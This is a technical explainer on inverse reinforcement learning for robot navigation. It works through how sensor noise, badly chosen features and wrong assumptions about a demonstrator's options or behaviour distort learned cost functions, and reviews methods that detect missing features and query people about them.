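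The learned weights set a trade-off between closeness and smoothness, so the robot's clearance is not fixed but varies with warning time and speed. If the demonstrators walked in an open hall where they saw each other 4 seconds ahead, the robot can reproduce their distances there and still pass within 9 cm of someone who steps out of a doorway. Raising the weight on closeness is an inefficient way to fix this because clearance grows with the cube root of the weight, so doubling the clearance takes eight times the weight. If the robot must keep a certain distance in every encounter, that distance has to be set as an enforced limit.

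The clearance also depends on which smoothness feature is used. With squared jerk, the cost of a swerve is proportional to d²/T⁵, so the clearance is proportional to T^(5/3) instead of T, as it is with acceleration. If a cost function with each feature reproduces a recorded clearance of 1.28 m with 4 seconds of warning, then with 2 seconds the acceleration version predicts 0.64 m and the jerk version predicts 0.40 m, which is a collision. The two features would be hard to tell apart using Pham's gentle walks.

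### How measurement noise distorts the smoothness weight

Cameras and laser scanners record positions, so a program has to calculate acceleration from them. The simplest way uses three successive positions:

a ≈ (x₊ − 2x + x₋)/Δt²

Here x₋, x and x₊ are the previous, current and next positions along one axis, and Δt is the time between measurements. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the errors in the three terms add σ², 4σ² and σ² to the variance of the numerator. The calculated squared acceleration is therefore too high, on average, by

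6σ²/Δt⁴

With a position error of 1 cm at ten measurements per second, noise adds 6 × 0.0001/0.0001 = 6 m²/s⁴ per axis to the squared acceleration. Over a 4-second move one metre sideways, it adds 24 m²/s³ to an integrated squared acceleration whose true value is 0.19 m²/s³. Measuring twice as often makes this excess sixteen times larger. For squared jerk, the excess at ten measurements per second is 2,000 m²/s⁶ per axis.

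Feature matching uses these values without correcting them. To match accelerations as large as those recorded, the model needs a small weight on acceleration. In the simplest case, where accelerations vary at random and no other feature matters, the weight is inversely proportional to the average squared acceleration. If the true average is 0.1 m²/s⁴ and the noise raises it to 6.1 m²/s⁴, the learned weight is 61 times too small, and the demonstrators appear almost indifferent to jerky motion. If the weight on closeness stayed the same, the clearance formula would give distances nearly four times too large, and the robot would lurch aside at the last moment to reach them.

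Programs smooth the positions before calculating accelerations because subtracting the noise afterwards can be too inaccurate. An engineer could estimate the noise by tracking a stationary object and subtract it from the recorded average. But if the noise contributes 6 to that average and the walkers contribute 0.05, a 1% error in the noise estimate is 0.06, which is more than the walkers' entire contribution.

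Fitting a curve to many positions averages out their errors. For example, a parabola fitted to ten positions covering one second reduces the excess from 6 to about 0.008 m²/s⁴. But a parabola has constant acceleration, so the fit removes a quick dodge and recovery within that second. Kretzschmar's cubic splines are more flexible, but their shape still depends on how far apart the control points are. Position and velocity match where neighbouring pieces join, but acceleration can jump. A squared-jerk feature calculated inside the pieces would miss those jumps.

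Maroger and colleagues measured positions 200 times a second and used a low-pass filter to remove fluctuations faster than ten per second. Without a filter, a measurement error of 1 mm at that sampling rate would add 9,600 m²/s⁴ to the average squared acceleration. An ideal filter would reduce this to about 0.3. However, the filter keeps the side-to-side sway of walking, which repeats about once a second. A sway of 2 cm to each side has an average squared acceleration of 0.31 m²/s⁴, more than six times that of moving 1 m aside in 4 seconds. A wheeled robot doesn't sway, so a smoothness weight learned from such data makes its motion less smooth than it could be.

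Gonon and Billard fit each track by minimising

Σ|fitted position − measured position|² + α Σ|acceleration|²

A larger α gives a smoother track. The track was smoothed with α = 0.01 s⁴ and time steps of 0.05 seconds. With one measurement per step, this smoothing keeps about 94% of a sideways movement that repeats every 4 seconds, half of one that repeats every 2 seconds and 6% of one that repeats every second. It removes most of the sway along with the noise, but also flattens any sudden dodge.

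After this smoothing, the acceleration feature (half the squared acceleration, averaged over the people in a scene) had an 80th percentile of 0.0185 m²/s⁴. Without smoothing, a 1 cm position error at ten measurements per second would add 6 m²/s⁴ to it, over 300 times as much. When α was too small, the program learned only a negligible weight for anticipated collisions. So noise can also distort the weights on features other than smoothness, probably because it hides the small accelerations people make to avoid each other.

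Too large an α has the opposite effect. The second term of the fit penalises squared acceleration, the same feature whose weight the program later learns, so stronger smoothing makes every walker look more averse to acceleration, whatever they preferred. An engineer can check for this by repeating the learning with half and with double the α. If the ratio between the closeness and acceleration weights changes eightfold, the clearance at a given warning time doubles or halves, and the engineer can't tell from the recordings alone which value is right.

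## How a poor choice of features produces a wrong preference

If the features are unsuitable, a learning program still finds the weights that best explain the recordings, and nothing in the result shows that anything is wrong. Yildirim and colleagues object to inverse reinforcement learning on these grounds. They argue that it spares the engineer from making assumptions about the reward, but that choosing the features beforehand reintroduces those assumptions.

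Five faults can give the robot a preference that the demonstrator doesn't have. A feature may be missing, two features may always vary together, a feature may never vary in the recordings, a feature's formula may have the wrong shape, or there may be too many features for the amount of data. Better recordings fix only some of these faults.

### A missing feature

The driver in the corridor example gave closeness to people a weight of 0.90 and each metre of path a weight of 1. Suppose this driver gives closeness to walls no weight. An engineer records the driver's runs along one side of a wide hall, where a person always stands against the wall. The near path runs along the wall, right past the person. The wide path goes out into the hall and is 0.5 m longer. As before, the driver takes the wide path 9 times in 10.

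The robot calculates closeness from a floor plan, which shows walls but not people. Because the person stands at the wall, closeness to the wall has the values that closeness to the person would have had: 4 on the near path and 1 on the wide one. If other recordings have already established that the weight on length is 1, then

3θ_wall − 0.5 = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and therefore θ_wall ≈ 0.90

The program has given distance to walls the weight that the driver gives distance to people. Its predictions fit the recordings perfectly, so the error appears only when people and walls are in different places.

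| Situation | Wide passes predicted by the learned weights | Wide passes by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing against a wall | 90% | 90% |
| Bare wall | 90% | 38% |
| Person in an open hall | 38% | 90% |

In the open hall there is no wall nearby, so the robot's cost function counts only the extra 0.5 m of the wide path. The maximum-entropy model therefore predicts a wide pass with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. A planner that always takes the lowest-cost path would drive close to the person there every time, but would take a detour of up to 2.7 m to avoid a bare wall.

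More recordings of the same kind don't correct the weight on walls. Going from 100 to 10,000 passes shrinks its standard error from 0.11 to 0.011, but the weight is still about 0.90.

If the person is there only some of the time, the learned weight depends on how often. Suppose half of the recorded passes have a person at the wall and half don't. The driver goes wide in 90% of the first group and 38% of the second, or 64% overall, which gives a weight of 0.36. With a person in 80% of the passes the weight is 0.62, and with a person in 20% it is 0.14. An engineer who recorded the driver on a busy day would therefore infer a stronger dislike of walls than one who recorded the same driver on a quiet day.

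Kim and Pineau's wheelchair data may contain a milder version of this fault. Their density feature doesn't distinguish people from objects. They recorded mostly in a lab, an open space full of people, and never in hallways or doorways. The high penalty on dense cells therefore probably reflects how the driver responded to people, but in a hallway the same penalty would apply to walls. They chose recording conditions different from those of their later tests to show that the method could cope with the change.

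### Two features that always vary together

Suppose the engineer adds a people detector and a feature for closeness to people, but keeps the recordings in which the person always stands at the wall. Both closeness features now fall from 4 to 1 on every wide pass, so the recordings determine only the sum of their weights, 0.90.

A program that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally at every step and stops at 0.45 each. With these weights, the model predicts that the driver will pass wide around a person in the open hall 70% of the time, but the driver actually does so 90% of the time. The model also predicts 70% beside a bare wall, where the driver goes wide 38% of the time. A planner using these weights would detour at most 1.35 m around the person, half of what the driver would accept.

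With a small L1 penalty, the result can depend on the features' units. If the wall feature fell from 4.4 to 1.1 instead of from 4 to 1, a weight of 0.82 on walls would explain the recordings as well as a weight of 0.90 on people. The penalty is lower for the smaller weight, so the program would put all the weight on walls and none on people, and the robot would behave as if it had no people detector.

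A few recordings beside a bare wall, or around someone in the middle of the hall, would separate the two features and let the program find the right weights. They wouldn't make up for a missing feature, because a robot with only the wall feature would still average over situations it can't tell apart, as it did with the busy and the quiet day.

### A feature that never varied

Kim and Pineau were surprised to get zero weights on crowd speed, and suggest that the people in the crowd all walked at similar speeds. If so, the weights are zero because the recordings contained no evidence about speed, and the driver may still have cared about it.

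The reason lies in the formula for the driver's choices. Suppose every cell that the wheelchair could enter next has medium crowd speed, and that bin has a weight w. The cost of every option then rises by w, and the probability of a move becomes

exp(−Q − w) / Σ exp(−Q′ − w) = exp(−Q) / Σ exp(−Q′)

Here Q is the cost of the move without the speed feature, and Q′ is that cost for each available move. The factor exp(−w) cancels, so the recordings are equally probable for any w. The L1 penalty is smallest at w = 0, so that value is selected.

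The program would also return zero if the driver didn't care about speed, or if the driver cared slightly and the feature improved the fit by less than the penalty. The list of weights alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. A full posterior distribution would reveal a feature that never varied, because its weight would remain as uncertain as it was before the recordings.

Kim and Pineau use the penalty to eliminate features that aren't needed to explain their recordings, but such a feature can still matter when the robot drives. Their depth camera has a range of about 5 m. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s towards a stationary wheelchair covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, and someone running at 4 m/s does so in 1.25 seconds. With zero weights on speed, two cells with the same density, direction and goal-distance bins get the same score, even if one contains a walker and the other a runner.

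To find out whether speed matters, an engineer would have to record the driver among runners or people with walking frames as well as ordinary pedestrians, and let the driver vary the wheelchair's speed.

### A formula with the wrong shape

Sometimes the engineer picks the right quantity but gives it a formula that can't express the preference. Suppose a driver likes to stay about 1 m from the right-hand wall of a wide hall, far enough to avoid scraping it and close enough to leave the middle free for others. The driver can choose among three lanes, 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m from the wall, and the robot's only feature is the inverse square of its distance to the wall.

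| Distance from the wall | Inverse square (per m²) | Driver's choices | Prediction after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 4 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 m | 1 | 80% | 38% |
| 1.5 m | 0.44 | 10% | 45% |

The recorded average of the feature is 0.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 1.24. The program matches this average with a weight of 0.28, but it assigns the highest probability to a lane that the driver takes one time in ten. A planner with this weight would take that lane on every trip. No other weight would make the planner choose the driver's usual lane, because the farthest lane always has the lowest cost when the weight is positive and the nearest lane does when it is negative.

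A different formula can hide the preference altogether. If the feature is the distance in metres, the driver's average is 1 m. Someone who picked among the three lanes at random would have the same average, so the learned weight is zero and the program treats all three lanes as equally good, even though the driver strongly prefers one. Three bins, one for each lane, would reproduce the driver's choices exactly.

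### Too many features for the data

Adding every feature an engineer can think of, to guard against missing features or wrong formulas, can also produce a wrong preference. A small set of recordings contains coincidences, and each added feature makes the program more likely to mistake one for a preference.

Suppose there are five recorded passes, four wide and one close. The engineer adds twelve yes/no features of the near path that have nothing to do with the driver's choice, such as whether it crosses a joint in the floor or runs under a lamp. Each feature has an independent one-half chance of being present in each pass. A feature singles out the close pass if it is present only there or absent only there. The chance that one feature does this is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does is 1 − (15/16)¹², or 54%.

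The program can then fit all five passes perfectly. Larger weights always make the recordings more probable, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit. The robot might learn from a coincidence that the driver passes close to people who stand under lamps. With ten passes, one of them close, the chance of such a coincidence falls to about 2%.

Kim and Pineau give this risk as another reason for their penalty, since they had twelve weights to learn from 17 short recordings. Each recording contains many moves, but their model treats every move as an independent choice. A driver who decides once to follow a group of people across the lab then makes dozens of similar moves, so the recordings contain less evidence than the number of moves suggests.

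The L1 penalty, used to guard against too many features, reduces the harm from coincidences in the demonstrations. However, it also gives zero weight to a feature that never varied, and it can pick arbitrarily between two features that vary together. A zero weight is therefore not enough to conclude that people are indifferent to a feature.

### Comparing feature sets in simulated crowds

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) object that researchers typically choose features ad hoc, without comparing alternatives or measuring how features affect the robot's task. They built a software framework for comparing features and learning algorithms, and used it to test two approaches to inverse reinforcement learning and several feature sets in large-scale simulations. They scored the resulting navigation with objective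 and subjective measures.

Yildirim and colleagues, discussing this work and that of Kretzschmar's group, write that larger feature sets produce more human-like navigation. This is plausible as a general trend because a larger set can express more preferences, but the claim comes from a short summary in a position paper and doesn't show which features are responsible. It also doesn't rule out coincidences when there are few recordings.

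In simulation, researchers can generate as many encounters as they need and test every feature set on the same ones. But a feature set may score well only because it resembles the formula that controls the simulated pedestrians.

Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that the weights are right. In the hall where a person always stands at the wall, a robot with only a wall feature would score as well as one with a feature for people. Distinguishing the two requires a test that includes people away from walls and walls without people.

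### Options the demonstrator never had

Even with the right features, the program can infer the wrong preference from the recordings if it is wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Suppose a parked trolley, too low for the robot's laser scanner to detect, blocks the wide path in three out of four corridor passes. The driver can then only wait or squeeze past the person, and squeezes past. When the wide path is free, the driver takes it 90% of the time as before, so 22.5% of all recorded passes are wide.

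The program assumes that the driver could always choose between the near and the wide path. With a weight of 1 on length, it calculates

3θ_closeness − 0.5 = ln(0.225/0.775) ≈ −1.24, and therefore θ_closeness ≈ −0.25

The negative weight means the robot's objective rewards closeness to people. Its planner would choose a path up to 0.74 m longer to pass closer to someone. If the trolley blocked only half of the passes, the weight would be 0.10, which has the right sign but is only a ninth of the correct value.

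Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet next to it will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

To measure the effect, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who moved across four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and patches of lava on the way. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route from a list of possible routes. The robot assumed a different list when it inferred the weights on lava and time. The researchers then calculated its regret, the true reward it lost compared with a robot that had assumed the right list. They ran 24 trials for each way the two lists can differ.

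| Where the best route appears | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Shorter | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Longer | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Longer | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Partly different | 2.06 |

The first two regret values are equal in size and opposite in sign because swapping the two lists turns one case into the other. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help. Freedman and colleagues prove that the regrets cancel on average if both orders of the lists are equally likely and the person would demonstrate the same route from either list.

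The median regret was zero in all five cases, so a wrong list usually did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad trials, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of that mean. In such a trial, the person has only poor routes to choose from and demonstrates the least bad one. The robot's list doesn't contain the person's other poor routes, so the demonstrated route is the worst one on it. The robot then infers that the person wants long routes through lava, the opposite of what the person wants. The trolley in the corridor has the same effect, since the robot's list includes the wide path that the driver couldn't take but not the option of waiting.

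The researchers also tested a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, because this makes the most harmful case less likely. Their results support this reasonable advice only in part. A longer list helped by 0.04 on average, which is small compared with the variation between trials. When the best route was missing from the person's list, giving the robot a longer list did some harm on average. A planner's grid already contains nearly every possible route, including ones that a driver never noticed, so for a robot in a corridor, recording which ways were open may help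 more than lengthening the list.

### What theory proves about wrong models of behaviour

The program also needs a rule for how people turn their preferences into moves, and real people don't follow any of the usual rules exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that rule are harmless. In their analysis, a person with a true reward function follows one rule, while the program assumes another and has unlimited data. They count the error as harmless if the reward the program finds always has the same best behaviour as the true one.

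The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error. The Boltzmann-rational model, which Kim and Pineau use, tolerates much more. It assumes that better moves are exponentially more likely, but the real person may follow any rule under which every move is possible and the best move is the most frequent one in every situation. The maximum-entropy model for step-by-step decisions tolerates more error than the first and less than the second.

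Skalse and Abate also apply a stricter test, in which the learned reward must rank all possible behaviours correctly, not just identify the best one. Under this test, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models are robust only to a wrong guess about how consistent the person is.

The difference between the two tests matters in the corridor. Suppose the driver is distracted in three of eight passes and picks a path at random in those. The share of wide passes falls from 90% to 75%, and with a weight of 1 on length, the program learns a closeness weight of 0.53. It still correctly ranks the wide path as better in this corridor. But the longest detour it would take falls from 2.7 m to 1.6 m, so it would wrongly reject a detour of 2 m.

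The 2022 analysis counts even a small difference in ranking as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between the learned and the true reward. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all behaviours in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the two reward functions, treated as vectors, is 60°.

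They prove that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the dynamics (how the surroundings change after each move) can produce a distance of about 0.5. This holds for all the usual models of behaviour.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can make the program learn the wrong weights. Suppose a driver swerves now to avoid being close to someone 20 time steps later. If the driver's discount factor is 0.99 per step, the later discomfort counts at 82% of its full value. If the program assumes 0.95, it counts the discomfort at only 36%, so it has to make the closeness weight 2.3 times the true one to explain the swerve. For an encounter five steps ahead, the learned weight would be only 1.2 times the true one. The learned weight therefore depends on how far ahead the recorded encounters were.

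Skalse and Abate also show that two people can behave almost identically and have very different rewards. This can happen, for example, when neither cares much about closeness. Suppose two drivers choose between a near and a wide path of equal length, and their closeness weights are 0.01 and −0.01. The first, who dislikes closeness, goes wide 50.75% of the time, and the second, who likes it, 49.25%. The program would need more than 4,000 passes just to reduce the standard error to 0.75 percentage points, the difference from 50%.

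These worst-case results show that some reward function leads to a large error, not that a typical one does. Many of the examples used in the proofs no longer apply if the program considers only a limited set of reward functions, such as weighted sums of four chosen features. Skalse and Abate raise this possibility, but add that the set must contain the true reward, which is hard to ensure.

Both papers assume that the reward functions the robot can learn include the driver's. Their theorems therefore don't cover a robot that lacks a feature for distance to people when the driver cares about it. Choosing fewer features makes the results less sensitive to a wrong model of the driver's behaviour, but makes it more likely that something the driver cares about is missing.

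Learning the model of behaviour from the same recordings doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program can't determine both a person's reward and their rule of behaviour from one set of data merely by preferring the simplest combination.

### When matching the behaviour is not enough

Skalse and Abate accept that a wrong reward is harmless if it produces the right behaviour in imitation, where the aim is to reproduce what the demonstrator did. They are concerned with programs meant to find out what people want.

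The robot with only a wall feature passes people just as the driver did, as long as they stand at the wall. When the person leaves, the robot still swings out around the empty spot, which is 0.5 units worse per pass by the driver's own standards. When the person moves into the open hall, the robot passes close by, which is 2.2 units worse than going wide.

The reply also depends on the behaviour matching, which matching the features doesn't ensure. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of those features. For the driver who prefers to stay 1 m from the wall, it isn't. The program matched the average of the inverse square exactly, but a robot that always drives 1.5 m from the wall gets ln 8, or about 2.1 units, less reward per pass than it would in the driver's favourite lane.

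A learned reward can also lead to the wrong behaviour when the robot's surroundings change. Skalse and Abate show that if a learned reward has the right best behaviour, it still does when only the starting position changes. No standard model of the demonstrator can guarantee this when the dynamics change, such as when a room is rearranged, the robot has weaker brakes, or pedestrians react differently. This is true even if the model describes the demonstrator perfectly, because several rewards fit the same demonstrated behaviour but can favour different behaviour under new dynamics. As with the other negative results, a limited set of features may remove the problem if it includes everything the demonstrator cared about.

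The reply is most likely to hold when the robot meets the same situations as the driver, but in those situations the robot could often have copied the driver's paths without learning a cost function.

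## Detecting a missing feature and asking people about it

In the hall where a person always stood against the wall, the program fitted the recordings perfectly with the wrong feature. When a missing feature doesn't coincide so closely with one the program already has, some of the driver's behaviour is left unexplained, and a program can measure how much. It can then exclude the unexplained behaviour from learning, or ask someone what is missing.

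### Measuring how well the features explain a person

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add one number to the maximum-entropy model:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·f(ξ))

β (beta) is the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and a large β means that the person nearly always takes the cheapest one. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the program considers only lists of weights whose squares add up to 1. β is then the overall size of the weights.

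For three features, Bobu and colleagues combine 19 lists of weights with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The program starts by treating all 171 combinations as equally probable. The researchers also generate 1,500 trajectories to represent everything the person could have done. For each demonstration, the program calculates how probable the demonstration was among those trajectories under each combination, and multiplies that combination's probability by the result. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every list of weights, no weights explain the demonstrations well, and a feature is probably missing.

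For the driver who likes to stay 1 m from the wall, the best fit with the inverse square of distance as the only feature has β = 0.28, and the costs of the three lanes differ by at most 1.0. If the feature is instead the robot's distance in metres from the driver's favourite lane, β is 4.2, the costs differ by 2.1, and the model reproduces the driver's choices exactly. The two values of β can't be compared directly, because β depends on the feature's units. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by running the program on a few simulated trajectories.

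When β is low, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or it can ignore the demonstration. Ignoring it needs no special rule, because at β = 0 every list of weights makes the demonstration equally probable, so the program's estimate of the weights does not change.

### Tests on a robot arm

Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The program had features for speed, height above the table and closeness to the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the program assigned high confidence to the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, for which there was no feature, the program assigned low confidence to all the weights, as intended.

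The test failed for some demonstrations when the arm made the same trip but the participants started from a different position. They again kept the cup away from their body, but some of their paths also stayed far from the laptop. The program inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Other participants took a short path over the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence was low overall but slightly higher for the laptop, so the varied demonstrations partly revealed the mistake.

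Confidence can also be too low when no feature is missing. The table feature adds up the cup's height along the path, so the path with the lowest total drops straight to the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration left the program's confidence low, although all 12 together gave the right answer.

Bobu and colleagues also let people correct the robot by pushing it while it moves. The program has to respond almost immediately, so it uses a shortcut. It finds the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

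β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose a robot's only feature is distance to the wall, with k = 2 and λ = 1. If someone pushes it with 3 units of force away from the wall and 1 unit backwards, only the 3 units affect the feature, so β = 2/(2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. If the backward push is 4 units instead, β falls to 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06, because most of the push had a purpose that the feature can't represent.

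The program converts β into a probability that the features explain the push, using trial pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the change in the weights by roughly that probability.

Another twelve people tested this method against one that always learns from a push. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the new method got significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since the method stops the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't supply the missing feature.

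### What carries over to a mobile robot

The idea of estimating β came from research on pedestrians, in which a robot relies less on its predictions when someone walks in a way that is unlikely under its model. The calculation for demonstrations also works for recorded drives, because it needs only features and a set of possible trajectories. But listing every combination of candidate weights becomes impractical. Three values for each of Kim and Pineau's twelve weights would give 3¹², or about 530,000, combinations before removing duplicates. Bobu and colleagues recommend sampling instead.

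Correlated features are a problem here too. When a person always stands at the wall, the learned weights are 0.90 on closeness to walls and 1 on length, with an overall size of 1.35. The driver's true weights, 0.90 on closeness to people and 1 on length, have the same overall size, so the error can't be detected from β.

If the person is there in only half of the passes, the learned weight on walls is 0.36 and the overall size falls to 1.06. A distracted driver can cause a similar drop even when no feature is missing. The driver who picked a path at random in three of eight passes had learned weights of 0.53 and 1, with an overall size of 1.13. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Their values of β also increase in steps of about three, so all these cases would fall nearest to β = 1.

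Adding features makes the test less likely to detect a missing one, because some combination of the features is more likely to fit any single demonstration by chance. More varied demonstrations counteract this.

### Unimportant, or not attended to?

A driver may ignore a feature because it doesn't matter to them or because they are busy with something else. A single β can't show which feature the driver neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own:

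P(ξ) ∝ exp(−(β₁θ₁f₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂f₂(ξ) + …))

A low β₁ means the person paid little attention to the first feature, and a low θ₁ means they don't care about it. Only the product β₁θ₁ affects the probability, so demonstrations alone can't separate the two explanations. The program has to find the features the person may have neglected and then ask about them.

The program identifies neglected features by how much they vary across demonstrations. A driver who attends to the distance to people but not to walls may pass people at 0.58 to 0.62 m every time, while the distance to walls ranges from 0.3 to 1.5 m. To decide how much variation is normal, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each feature. The program compares the recordings with both groups and picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant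 to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. When the program learns from the original demonstrations, it assigns a low β to the neglected feature and a high β to the others. For the new demonstrations it does the reverse.

On a mobile robot, varied surroundings could easily look like inattention in this test. In the clearance example, the same weights produced a distance of 1.28 m with 4 seconds of warning and 0.64 m with 2 seconds. A driver with steady preferences would seem inattentive if some encounters happened in an open hall and others at doorways. A feature that never varied, such as the crowd's speed in Kim and Pineau's recordings, would look carefully controlled. To prevent these errors, the simulated demonstrators would have to face the same surroundings as the real driver.

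Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. They gave three demonstrations for each of two features per condition. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 equals the full range of rewards across the test trajectories.

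| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation was significantly better than the alternatives, though the gain was small and came mostly from the different values of β. Without them, the demonstrations given after an explanation also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When the researchers used different values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation thus helped mainly by giving the program information about what people were attending to. It didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot and two preferred no guidance.

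The experiment didn't test whether the method can recognise real indifference, because the researchers told every participant that all the features mattered. The explanation was also always about the right feature, whereas a robot's own test might pick the wrong one. The only test resembling navigation was a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid with one obstacle. There the method did as well as a version that was told which feature the demonstrator had neglected.

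### Asking people to compare two trajectories

Someone who neglected a feature in their demonstrations may find that feature hard to demonstrate well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead shows people two trajectories and asks which they prefer. The program keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

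In the corridor, some questions are more informative than others. Suppose the weights (0.90, 1) and (1.40, 4) on closeness and length are equally probable. Both predict that the driver will choose a wide pass with a 0.5 m detour 90% of the time, so asking about that pass provides no information about which weights are right. With a 2 m detour, the predictions are 67% and 2%, and one answer provides on average about 0.4 of the 1 bit needed to identify the right weights.

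In simulations with a robot arm, this approach recovered 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two neglected features, under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the program used its knowledge of which features were neglected and whether the questions came with an explanation naming the feature. Both the knowledge and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanation also made the questions easier and reduced the workload, but participants didn't significantly prefer it. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features.

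A drawback of explanations is that people who follow them ignore everything else. A person who looks only at closeness will choose the wide pass whether the detour is 0.5 m or 20 m. From these answers, the robot can learn that closeness matters, but not how much path length it is worth, which it needs to know. Merker and colleagues observed this in simulation. When only one feature was neglected, questions with explanations improved the reward at first and then made it worse. They suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but leave the details to later work.

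### Teaching the robot a new feature

All these questions concern features that the robot already has. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let people teach the robot a missing feature. When a push produces a low β, the robot asks for about ten *feature traces*. In each trace, the person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach closeness to a laptop, someone starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable.

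A small neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1. Every earlier position on a trace should have a higher value than every later one, and the program treats each such pair as a comparison:

P(s is stronger than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Here φ (phi) is the new feature and s and s′ are two positions. All traces should also start at about the same feature value, near 1, and end at about the same value, near 0. Ten traces of 39 positions each provide 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between them, so a few movements produce a lot of data. The program adds the new feature with a weight of zero and then uses the original push to update that weight.

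On a real arm, an expert taught six features, including one for keeping away from a person, with more distance in front of them than at their side. In three tasks with one missing feature, the rewards learned with the taught features were closer to the true rewards than those a neural network learned from full demonstrations, regardless of the number of traces or demonstrations. Twelve other people, all with a technical background, taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. But the researchers had told them what to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature themselves.

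Traces could help when a feature's formula has the wrong shape, since nobody has to choose an inverse square or a Gaussian. But the comparisons give only the order of the positions, so how steeply the feature falls between the two ends also depends on the network and on how closely spaced the recorded positions are. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to trace an abstract feature such as comfort, and that slowing down near objects may be harder to teach than distance. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* starts from a correction, but its longer journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers learning from demonstrations. In that case, people first teach each feature separately with traces, then demonstrate how to combine them.

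*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a neural network to learn the whole reward, so it doesn't need a separate step for missing features. The person can give demonstrations, corrections and preferences in any order. The program makes small changes to a trajectory that the person demonstrated or corrected, and trains the network to score the original higher than the altered versions. It treats rankings of trajectories as comparisons too. In a user study with a robot arm, participants preferred this method to the alternatives, and the robot's movements matched the intended tasks better. But treating every small change as worse assumes that the person attended to every detail. If a driver happened to pass 5 cm closer to a wall than usual, the method would treat that as intentional.

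### Who can answer for the passers-by

The methods ask for different kinds of work.

| Method | What the person does | Amount in the study |
|---|---|---|
| One β, from demonstrations | Guides the arm through the task | 12 demonstrations, one per person |
| One β, from corrections | Pushes the arm when it goes wrong | Two recorded rounds per task |
| Feature traces | Moves the arm away from what it should avoid | 10 traces per feature |
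| Targeted demonstrations | Guides the arm while attending to one feature | 3 demonstrations per feature |
| Targeted comparisons | Chooses between two animated trajectories | 10 choices per feature |

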